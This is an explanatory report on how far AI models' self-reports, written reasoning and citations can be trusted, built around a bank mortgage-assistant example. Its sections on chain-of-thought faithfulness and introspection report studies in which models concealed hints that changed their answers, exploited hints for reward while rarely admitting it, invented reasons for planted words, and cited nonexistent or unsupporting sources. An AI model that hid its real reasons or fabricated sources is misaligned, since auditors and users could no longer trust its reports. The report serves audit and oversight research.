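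Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that were already in the base when they trained the adapter. For two such behaviours, 8% and 10% of responses gave a correct description, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter. Without any adapter, the rates were 0%. The lower rates for behaviours already in the base matter because that is where a supplier's oldest and most widespread faults would be. When applied to the original model, the adapter mostly produced behaviours from its own training set.

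For the bank, an adapter might reveal that fine-tuning has taught its assistant to quote 2% regardless of the schedule. That would be worth knowing before customers use the assistant. But evidence of a general tendency cannot establish where the 2% the assistant quoted last Tuesday came from.

### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought might seem a better source for an auditor than a report written afterwards. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

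A common test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

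*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so the low figures of 2025 are not a fixed limit on what models can do.

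Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. The gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of classification method.

Young also counted keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though part of the gap may exist simply because final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. A customer who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

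Whether a model reports an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In an experiment that Young reviews, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most questions about sources concern helpful influences, such as a document that supplied the right figure, so a model could be good at flagging manipulation but bad at reporting where its answers come from.

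### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. Suppose the bank's assistant writes in its reasoning that the schedule lists 2% and that 2% of £200,000 is £4,000. An engineer changes the 2% in the reasoning to 3% and lets the model continue. If the final answer becomes £6,000, it depended on that line, but if it stays at £4,000, the model got the figure some other way.

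*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this approach, inserting errors and measuring their effect on what follows, and its title lists task difficulty as a factor. Earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Other work cited there found that a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning long afterwards. An assistant hardly needs written steps to answer the bank's question, which only requires finding one number in a table, so its reasoning may be a worse guide than the reasoning for a difficult proof.

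Models can also correct an error internally and leave the mistaken step in the text, according to research summarised in *Opening the Black Box* (2026). An auditor who followed the written steps would then reach a different answer from the one the customer received.

Auditors also cannot count on reasoning staying as informative as it is now. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and auditors need techniques that go beyond reading it.

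One such technique compares the text with the computation behind it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the network's internal activity into words, layer by layer, for each token of the reasoning. They then train a classifier to recognise patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. This requires access to the network's internal activity, which a bank that rents a closed model does not normally have.

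### Can a model observe its own internal states?

A model could in principle report truthfully on its computation if the report drew on that computation. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes experiments that test this. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity in the model that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual.

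Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the concept in only about 20% of trials. A detection counted only if the model reported the intrusion before using the word, so it could not have inferred the concept by rereading its own reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other models tested, and Anthropic expects the ability to grow in more capable models.

In a second experiment, the researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model usually called it an accident. When the researchers also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The report depended on internal activity, which is evidence against pure invention, but it was false because the researchers had put the word there.

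### A best guess about itself

Naomi Saphra, who researches language models, has criticised confessions, arguing that a self-report is only the model's best guess about its own behaviour. The model has learned from many written examples of people explaining themselves, so it can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what happened in the network. Training on judged reports improves the guesses where the judge can tell good reports from bad ones, but elsewhere it may only make them more convincing.

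There is some evidence that the guesses can be well informed. A model writing a confession has the same weights as the model that gave the answer, and Barak and colleagues point out that it can draw on the internal activity from that answer through the attention mechanism. They have not yet established how much this helps. One test they propose is to compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's.

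Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small adapter, a fixed set of numbers added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the information was already in the network and easy to bring out. They do not claim that the method produces introspection in the strict sense. The result does not refute Saphra, because the model's reports are still informed guesses, but it means the quality of those guesses can be measured and improved.

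OpenAI's main reply is that it intended confessions as one layer among several, alongside monitoring of written reasoning and training on its policies. How much a layer adds depends on how many violations it catches that the others miss. Suppose confessions miss 26% of violations and a second check misses 20%. If the failures are independent, both miss only about 5%. If confessions also miss every violation that the second check misses, both miss 20%.

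Confessions and written reasoning probably share some weaknesses, since ambiguous instructions could mislead both the model that answers and another model that checks it. But they also seem to have different ones. A confession follows a fixed form and may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which free reasoning might mention. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, Barak and colleagues found that a monitor with confessions often did worse than one with the written reasoning, though adding confessions helped in some cases. Confessions are therefore probably not the first layer to rely on for questions about what caused an answer.

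### What an auditor needs besides the report

An auditor needs the audit trail, preferably one kept by a second party, to check a report that the assistant followed the bank's rules. The auditor can then compare the 2% with the schedule in force at the time. The confession saves the auditor time by pointing to the likely problem.

Checking a claim about causes, such as that the assistant relied on the schedule, requires running the removal test many times on the same version of the model. Checking a report about learned tendencies requires tests of behaviour, such as asking a few hundred mortgage questions with different charges in the schedules. These tests would quickly confirm or refute an adapter's report that the assistant always quotes 2%.

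The auditor also needs the reporting method's error rates, measured on cases where the truth is known. The bank could plant mistakes in some test conversations and count how many the assistant reports, then count how often it reports mistakes in conversations that have none. Both rates should come from mortgage questions like the ones customers ask, because results in OpenAI's tests varied so much across kinds of task.

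Finally, an auditor has to examine replies for which the assistant reported no problem, because checking only the reported violations will never reveal the unreported ones. If the auditor draws 300 of these clean reports at random, checks them against the record and finds no violations, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate among clean reports is below 1%. At a bank that answers 10,000 mortgage questions a month, up to 100 customers a month could still get a wrong answer that was reported as clean.

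## Can a model be trained to name the documents it learned from?

A model gives an internal citation when it cites a document in its training data from its weights, without a search. If the fee schedule had been in the bank assistant's training data, the assistant might answer "2%" and name the schedule even with only the question in its context. Developers can teach a model to do this, but they have to change its training text. In the main tests so far, fewer than half of the citations were correct.

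### Why pretraining loses the source

A web page that states a mortgage charge rarely repeats its title afterward, so learning to link the charge to the title hardly ever lowers the pretraining loss. The charge ends up stored only implicitly in the model's weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored this way is hard to trace to its origin and expensive to update.

Wikipedia is a partial exception because its titles usually name the article's subject. A model that can answer a question about George Harrison can often infer the article's title too.

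### Identifiers in the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, continued the pretraining of an existing model on documents that contained unique identifiers, which linked the text to its source. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer questions and add the identifier of a supporting document.

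The BioCite corpus has 100,000 documents about fictitious people, each with facts from two to four biographies. In one document, Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX and Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. The document's identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", is made from the surnames of the four people in it. In one fine-tuning example, the question is where Lora Johnston works, and the answer is "Microsoft Teams" followed by the identifier.

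The fine-tuning examples came from half of the documents and the main test questions from the other half. So the model had read the test documents with their identifiers but had never practised citing them.

Citation accuracy depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the end, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question contains only one fact, so the model cited the test documents poorly. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both a correct answer and a correct citation for about 42% of all questions.

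Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. An alternative kept one identifier at the end of each document and taught the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked, but it made replies longer. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

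The identifiers contain pieces of surnames, so the model could have been guessing from the names. Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about people with the same surname, and the lists overlapped very little (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). The model also scored 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers, so it had evidently learned to link facts to documents. But BioCite's sentences follow fixed templates, and each fact belongs to one document, which makes the task much simpler than citing real text.

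### Active Indexing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITE PRETRAIN*, moved to real documents. Their corpus of about 390 million tokens has four main parts, each with its own questions:

| Documents | Question set | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | ASQA | Long, often from several documents |
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive | ELI5, from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | Long, with several claims |
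| Scientific papers from arXiv | SciQAG | Short, from one paper |
| Fictional documents written after the models' training | RepliQA | Short, from one document |

The identifiers are titles. In a preliminary test, a small model given a paper's text ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the identifiers were numerical codes that grouped similar papers together. Where titles were missing or duplicated, a language model wrote new ones.

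The simpler of the two methods, Passive Indexing, adds the title after each chunk of text. This suits a model that has to recognise a passage it has read, but users ask about facts in their own words. Active Indexing, which has two parts, therefore adds questions and answers that language models write from the documents.

The source-to-fact half consists of questions about what a named document contains. One example asks how, according to the Wikipedia article on the director Jack Arnold, the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* relates to his career. The generated answer is that he directed several episodes, but it also places the series in the 1950s, although the series ran from 1971 to 1973. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text can introduce such errors, and here training would teach the model to attribute one to a named source.

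In the fact-to-source half, the question doesn't name a document, and the answer gives a title after each claim. One question asks how molecular weight and chemical modification affect the use of polypropylene, a plastic, in composites. The answer says that attaching maleic anhydride to the plastic improves its bond with clay, and cites a paper on that material. For natural fibres, it cites another paper, on hemp composites.

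For the bank, the question in a source-to-fact example would be what charge the fee schedule gives. In a fact-to-source example, the question would be what early repayment costs, and the answer would be "2%, according to the fee schedule", which is much closer to what a customer needs. Fact-to-source examples were also more effective in the tests, though using both kinds usually gave the best results.

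Together, the two halves added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus. The longest training run took 320 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, compared with 43 hours for Passive Indexing at the same model size.

### How often the citations are right

Huang and colleagues score answers and citations separately. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of claims with adequate support. If an answer contains four claims and five citations, and three of the citations support their claims, precision is 60%. If those three fully support only two of the four claims, recall is 50%.

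GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, splits each long answer into claims, and another model judges whether the cited document supports each claim. For short answers, a program checks whether the citation matches the one document the question is based on. The table gives citation precision for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

| Question set | Qwen, fine-tuning only | Qwen, Passive Indexing | Qwen, Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
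|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| ELI5 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| SciQAG | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| RepliQA | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The largest gain was 30.2 percentage points on SciQAG, where citation precision rose from 2.4% to 32.6%. This is a large improvement, but about two in three citations were still wrong. Recall was close to precision for this model. Accepting only one document as correct slightly understates the model's accuracy, because in 7% of the RepliQA cases that Huang and colleagues checked, the model cited a different document that did support its answer.

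GPT-4.1 gave better answers, scoring 52.7% for correctness on ASQA compared with 27.6% for Qwen with Active Indexing. Its citation scores of zero should be read with some caution, because it had only three worked examples and no training on this list of titles. A language model had written some of the titles for the benchmark, so GPT-4.1 could hardly have guessed them. The comparison still shows that a model can answer many questions correctly without being able to name sources on request.

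Larger models cited better after Active Indexing. Citation precision on RepliQA was 10.5% with 3 billion parameters, 24.4% with 7 billion and 30.8% with 14 billion. With Passive Indexing it stayed between 1.8% and 2.4% at all three sizes, so size did not make up for poor training text. Nobody knows yet whether the gains continue in models many times larger.

More synthetic text also helped, and in a separate experiment on RepliQA alone, precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original. Showing the model the same text and titles more often raised its success at naming the title from 27.0% to 74.6% when it was given a full document, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it was given a question and its own answer. Active Indexing scored 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tests. Rewording the facts without practising citation also did worse than Active Indexing, so the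 model seems to need both rewording and citation practice.

Some of this success could come from matching a question's topic to a likely title. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each RepliQA question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. Precision was 55.9% where the title was easy to guess and still 40.0% where it was hardest. But titles can still mislead the model. When asked about Boston's digital divide, it cited a document on technology in smart cities that did not contain the answer.

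Continued pretraining on RepliQA alone also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 56.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy fell almost as far when the text contained no titles, so the narrow training data was probably the main cause.

### Why every cited title exists

Both research groups restrict what the model can write as a citation. When a citation begins, a program assigns zero probability to any token that cannot continue a known identifier. Suppose the only titles on the bank's list that start with "Mortgage" are "Mortgage Fee Schedule" and "Mortgage Terms". After "Mortgage", the model can choose only "Fee" or "Terms". Even a network with random weights would produce real titles under this rule.

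The constraint therefore prevents the invented references that Naboulsi and others found in fine-tuned models, however the model is trained, but it can't make a citation correct. Under the same constraint, the Qwen model that was only fine-tuned chose the right paper on SciQAG 0.6% of the time.

A wrong but real title can also be harder to spot than an invented one, because a reader has to open the document to see that it is irrelevant. When Huang and colleagues asked why online communities crumble as they grow, the model gave a good answer, but none of its citations supported it. For several claims, it cited an article about the far right in Canada.

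### Why fine-tuning on answers is not enough

Fine-tuning can teach a model to cite, but the model can name the right title for a document outside the fine-tuning examples only if its weights already link the fact to that title. The weights partly do this for Wikipedia, which is why fine-tuning alone reached 20.0% on ASQA. They held almost no such links for scientific papers.

A stricter judge would not solve this. Suppose the bank rewarded only correct titles and the model initially gave the correct title 0.6% of the time. About six of every 1,000 replies would earn a reward, and those six would teach the model little about the documents behind the other 994 questions. Developers have to include the identifiers with the documents during pretraining or continued pretraining.

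Active Indexing uses questions and answers, as fine-tuning does, but it requires someone with access to the documents to write examples across the whole corpus, with the correct title in each, and train the weights on them. *Internalizer* (2026), which stores documents in small sets of extra weights, likewise labels each chunk with its document and position to prepare for later citation tasks.

A bank that rents a closed model normally can't do any of this. Even if its supplier did, the model would need more training if the charge changed from 2% to 1.7%. Until that training was done, the assistant could give the old figure and cite a schedule that no longer contains it.

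### What does an internal citation prove?

The citation scores measure whether the named document supports the answer or is the one the question came from, but not whether that document caused the answer.

Huang and colleagues argue that because a model trained with Active Indexing learns each fact alongside its document's title, a title it later produces is evidence of where the fact came from as well as of support for it. This would be more convincing if the model had learned the fact only alongside that title. On SciQAG, the Qwen model scored 65.9% for correctness with no continued pretraining and 66.6% after Active Indexing. Most of what it needed for its answers was therefore available before it learned the titles, and it could have learned a fact from one document and its citation from another.

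The documents in RepliQA are fictional, so the model could not have read them before. Without them, it still answered 24.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.9% after Active Indexing, so general knowledge and guessing account for many correct answers. In 6.2% of the cases checked, the model cited the correct document but gave a wrong answer.

BioCite offers a stronger case for causation because each invented fact belongs to one document. If the model knows where Lora Johnston works, it almost certainly learned this from that document or a shuffled copy. But that inference relies on knowing how the researchers built the corpus, and nobody can make it for a fact that appears on many web pages.

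Retraining without the cited document would test causation directly, but this is usually too expensive for large models, so researchers instead estimate the influence of training examples after training. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), it is still an open research question where in its pretraining data a model learned something. An internal citation is a good lead, but it does not prove that the model learned the information from the cited document.

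### Internal citations as a fallback for search

A model with internal citations can also use retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues compared the approaches on RepliQA with good retrieval and with poor retrieval, in which most documents came from a weaker keyword search. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
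| Retrieved documents only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Retrieved documents first, memory if they seem insufficient | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Retrieved documents and memory together | 59.2% | 36.1% |

With good retrieval, memory added almost nothing. The model was also poor at detecting when retrieved documents had led it to a wrong answer. In cases where memory alone was right and good retrieval alone was wrong, the method that used memory second gave the right answer only 6.0% of the time.

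Once training is complete, answering from retrieved documents took about 130 times as many input tokens per question as answering from memory. But a bank has a modest number of documents that change often, and it can search them well. Internal citation would be most useful to the bank as a backup when the search fails.

### Quotations that a program can check

A model can also make its statements easier to verify by repeating its training text word for word. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this with Quote-Tuning. The method needs no identifiers in the training text, because a program outside the model looks for the quotations.

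The program takes every run of 25 characters in a reply and checks whether the same run appears in Wikipedia. The score, which Weller, Marone and colleagues, in *According to*, introduced, is

QUIP = (25-character runs found in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character runs in the reply)

The runs overlap, so a reply of 124 characters contains 100 of them. If 40 appear in Wikipedia, the score is 40%.

To train a model, Zhang and colleagues sample several replies to a question and pair one that quotes more with one of similar length that quotes less. In one pair, both replies correctly state that the quiz show *Jeopardy!* is older than *Wheel of Fortune*, but one scores 31.4% for quoting and the other 1.99%. They then use direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce replies that quote more.

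The average score of Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions people had typed into Google. Simply asking the model to rely on Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%. The base Llama 2 model's score on continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. Accuracy on general tests fell by less than two percentage points.

Some answers also became more accurate. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James and scored 3.9%. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, and scored 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not reward truth directly, so the improvement probably comes from the quality of Wikipedia.

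This output-level fine-tuning makes the model quote more often. It works because the program can check directly for quotation, which is what the reward is meant to increase. The program can also run on each new reply and highlight the quoted parts, so readers don't have to trust the model to identify them.

The check has limits. A run of 25 characters is only about four or five words, and many short fragments can score as well as one long quotation, even if the model joins them into a false sentence. The score also doesn't identify the page a quotation came from, a step that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. A match with Wikipedia doesn't prove that the model learned the words there, because other websites often carry the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues could only presume that Llama 2's training data included Wikipedia, since Meta has not published the data.

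## What do retrieval and citation mechanisms guarantee?

When a system fetches documents to answer a question, its software can record everything it gives the model. A developer can use that record to guarantee three properties of a citation, whatever the model writes: the cited document exists, the quoted words appear in it, and the model had it in its context. Whether the document supports the claim still depends on the model. Products differ in how many of the three properties they guarantee.

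### From a document to a cited answer

Before any customer asks a question, the bank's software splits its documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, which can introduce mistakes. Suppose the fee schedule has the heading "Five-year fixed mortgages" above a row that reads "Early-repayment charge: 2%". If the software splits the page between them, the passage containing the row won't name the product. Developers reduce this risk by letting passages overlap or by repeating the heading in each passage.

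When a question arrives, the software ranks the passages against it. A keyword search favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words. A vector search uses a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the question's list q with a passage's list d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question is (3, 4) and the passage on charges is (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage on branch opening hours at (4, −3) scores 0. Comparing passages this way lets the software match "paying off my mortgage early" with "early-repayment charge", which share only one word. But the score measures similarity of meaning, so last year's schedule will score almost as well as this year's unless the software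 also filters by date.

The software then numbers the best few passages and puts them in the context with the question and an instruction to cite by number. The model can't read anything the search left out. If the right row is among the top five passages for 90% of questions, even the best model can't cite it for the other 10%.

The model then writes its answer, and it can still take a figure from its weights instead of the passages.

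Developers can attach the citations at different points. Some systems have the model select quotations and then write an answer from them. Others have it write a marker such as "[2]" after each claim. In a third design, a separate program searches for a passage that matches each sentence of the finished answer. If that program searches the whole archive, it may cite a document that the model never received. The citation could still be useful to the customer, but it would not show which documents the model had. Even when the model did have the cited document, the citation does not show whether the model relied on it.

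### The early systems

The design of WebGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, guaranteed that the quotations it collected matched their sources. The model collected references by issuing a command to quote text, and the browser accepted the quotation only if the text appeared on the current page.

DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022. While the model wrote a quotation, a program restricted it to words that came next in the source. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of Reddit questions from ELI5. The quotations were exact in both cases, so the failures had other causes, such as a quotation that didn't support the answer.

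In 2023, researchers at Princeton released ALCE, a benchmark that uses a second model to check whether cited passages support each statement. On the benchmark's questions from Reddit, even the best systems lacked complete citation support about half the time. Today's models are much stronger, but developers still have to test for support separately.

### Quotations that the software copies

Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer documentation for a feature of Claude, describes a current version of this approach. The developer sends documents with the question and turns on citations. Software splits plain text into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes each citation in a standard format, and the software converts it into a location in the document and the text at that location.

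In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the grass points to characters 0 to 20 and the one for the sky to characters 20 to 36. The software extracts the quotation from the document, so the model cannot misquote it.

The programmer Simon Willison compares the feature to Deterministic Quoting, a pattern Matt Yeung described earlier, in which the system copies quotations without letting the model rewrite them. Willison also notes that developers still have to find the relevant documents themselves.

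In a simplified version of this check, the bank's software numbers the sentences in the schedule from 1 to 40, and the right one is number 12. The software can reject a citation to sentence 57 because no such sentence exists. But if the model cites sentence 13, the software copies that sentence, and the customer sees an exact quotation about the wrong mortgage.

In the May 2026 edition of its documentation, Anthropic stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". It also reported that the citation feature was much more likely to cite the most relevant quotations than prompting alone, but gave no figures. The current edition omits the guarantee, though it describes the same conversion from pointer to text.

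Neither edition says that every claim will have a citation. The current edition advises developers who extract data to check that each value has at least one citation, because the software doesn't guarantee it, and warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common data format, may produce few or no citations.

A copied quotation can still mislead in several ways:

- The software extracts the text of a PDF before splitting it into sentences. If the extraction jumbles the columns of a fee table, the quotation will match the extracted text but not the printed page.
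- Claude can read a document's title but can't cite it. If the schedule's date appears only in the title, no quotation can include it.
- The sentence "The early-repayment charge is 2%" may come just before "No charge applies after the fifth year." Quoting only the first would mislead a customer in year six.

For lists and tables, developers can set the units themselves. The bank could make each row a separate block that includes the product, the charge and the date.

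### Links to pages and files

Citations to web pages usually carry less detail. In OpenAI's web search tool, each citation contains the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the answer. By default, the answer includes citations for addresses found in the search results. OpenAI's file citations contain an identifier, a filename and a position. Neither format includes the supporting passage, so a customer who follows a citation to a 60-page document has to search for the relevant line.

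Google returns a list of retrieved sources and a second list that links parts of the answer to them. In Google's example about the Euro 2024 football final, characters 0 to 85 of the answer link to the first source, and characters 86 to 210 link to both the first and the second. This lets an application show which sentence goes with which source, but it doesn't prove that the source supports the sentence.

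The table compares what the different designs secure. "No" means that the property depends on the model or on a further check.

| Design | Document exists | Quoted words are in it | Model had it | It supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model types a title or link as ordinary text | No | No | No | No |
| Software accepts only addresses from the search results | Yes, when the search index was last updated | No | At least the search result | No |
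| Software copies text from a numbered passage in the context | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate program finds and copies a passage afterwards | Yes | Yes | Only if it searches the context alone | No |

Restricting a model to known titles, as in the experiments on internal citation, secures only the first property.

### Why support is different

A program can check a quotation by comparing characters, but checking whether a source supports a claim requires judging what both texts mean. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact gave an example involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok cited a Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that preparations for a government office in Manchester had begun before Andy Burnham's election as an MP, but the notice did not show this.

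A claim can also be false even when the cited source supports it. In another of Full Fact's tests, a Gemini model falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to fake news articles, which may well have supported the claim.

The bank could guarantee support by showing only the copied sentence, since a sentence always supports itself. But the model could still choose a sentence that doesn't answer the question, and customers would lose the explanation and the £4,000 calculation.

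Another option is to have a second model check each claim against its passage. If 500 of 10,000 monthly answers (5%) contain an unsupported claim, a checker that catches 80% of them would miss 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 good answers, it would stop 475 of them, more than the 400 bad answers it catches. These rates are illustrations, but they show why the bank would have to measure both kinds of error.

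### What audits of links have found

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight chatbots with web search in March 2025. Researchers gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its top three results.

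Futurism's *Study Finds That AI Search Engines Are Wrong an Astounding Proportion* reports that the chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT Search linked to the wrong article nearly 40% of the time and gave no link another 21% of the time. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* adds that Gemini and Grok 3 gave invented or dead links in over half of their answers.

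Some links worked but led to copies of the article on other websites, so the quoted words were on the page but the original publisher got no credit. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accurate citations. The results are mainly useful as an early measurement, because all these products have since changed and identifying an article from an excerpt is a different task from supporting an answer with sources.

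In *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026), James Agresti, president of the US policy research group Just Facts, describes a more recent test. He asked four paid chatbots (ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7) 100 multiple-choice questions on US politics. He also asked them to list the addresses of their sources, and they gave 419.

| Result | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
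| Page did not exist | 104 | 25% |
| Page did not answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| Page was unrelated to the issue | 18 | 4% |
| Page contradicted the chatbot's answer | 15 | 4% |
| Just Facts judged the page false | 13 | 3% |
| Remaining sources, which Just Facts counted as valid | 192 | 46% |

The share of valid sources ranged from 32% for Grok to 57% for ChatGPT. But the chatbots answered about 82% of the questions correctly, so they often gave the right answer with an invalid source.

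Just Facts wrote the questions and judged the sources itself. Some of its judgements could be disputed on political grounds, though whether a page exists is much easier to settle. A link checker would have removed the 104 missing pages, but 110 of the other 315 (35%) didn't answer the question, were unrelated or contradicted the answer.

Agresti doesn't state whether web search was on. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned Just Facts in the text they displayed while working, but the name could have come from a search or from their training data. We therefore can't treat the 46% as an error rate for retrieval. Agresti also wanted the answers and sources in a spreadsheet, so the models may have typed the web addresses as ordinary text instead of using their products' citation features.

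Ahrefs, which sells tools for search-engine marketing, found far fewer broken links. Its *New Study* covers 16 million addresses cited by AI assistants and counts those that returned a 404, the code for a missing page. The rate was 2.38% for ChatGPT, 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Copilot. The comparable rate for Google Search was 0.84%, according to beSpacific's *New Study*, so of the four assistants only ChatGPT was clearly worse.

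The gap between 25% and 2.38% probably has several causes. Just Facts required sources for every question, and Naboulsi found that asking for sources greatly increases fabrication. Ahrefs counted each URL once, no matter how often an assistant cited it. A 404 check also misses pages that load but are unrelated to the claim.

Good evidence is scarcer for research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. BroBible's *Study*, a news account of a preprint on AI search engines, reports that about one-third of claims were biased and unsupported by the cited sources. This figure combines bias with lack of support, so it doesn't measure citation errors alone.

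### How a system with search can give a broken link

A model with a search tool may not use it for every answer. Ahrefs notes that assistants combine web search with what they learned in training. If a model answers from memory, it may recall the address of a page that has since moved, or invent one that fits a website's usual pattern.

In the Just Facts test, 86 of the 104 missing pages had no record in Google or the Internet Archive, a public store of old web pages. The models probably invented most of these, though the archive is incomplete. The other 18 had apparently existed at some point.

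A model can also find the right page and then miscopy its address. If an address has 40 tokens and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 4% of its addresses will contain an error. When the model writes only "[3]" and the software looks up the address, this kind of error can't happen. The model can still choose the wrong number, but the link will work.

Finally, a page can disappear after a search engine indexes it and before a customer clicks the link. If the bank replaces the schedule at the same address, the link still works but no longer leads to the evidence. Opening every link before sending the answer would catch pages that are already missing. To deal with later changes, the bank has to store a copy of the page the assistant used.

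### Real sources and wrong answers

Working links to respectable sources are a poor guide to accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 2,400 responses about US elections from six developers' models and found no clear correlation between citation habits and accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini performed similarly well, though they differed greatly in the number and kind of sources they cited. Meta's Muse Spark often cited social media, but the responses that did so were inaccurate about as often as its others.

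In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors. It had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its findings need confirmation from human graders.

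Much of the problem seems to come from the search step. TechRadar's *Según un nuevo estudio, los chatbots con IA se equivocaron* reports that retrieval failures caused more than 70% of the errors Forum AI observed, and that chatbots often answered correctly when they found reliable information. A system can therefore prove that the model had the document it cited, even if the search never retrieved the document it needed.

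Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tests this more directly by comparing how well models fact-check claims with and without evidence selected for the task. The selected evidence raised the best setup's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every verdict category equally and has a maximum of 1, from 0.27 to 0.90. Nearly all the sources that search-enabled models chose were credible, so credible sources alone were not enough. The 0.90 shows how well a model can do when given the right evidence, but the bank's assistant would have to find that evidence itself.

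## Does a correct citation show what the model relied on?

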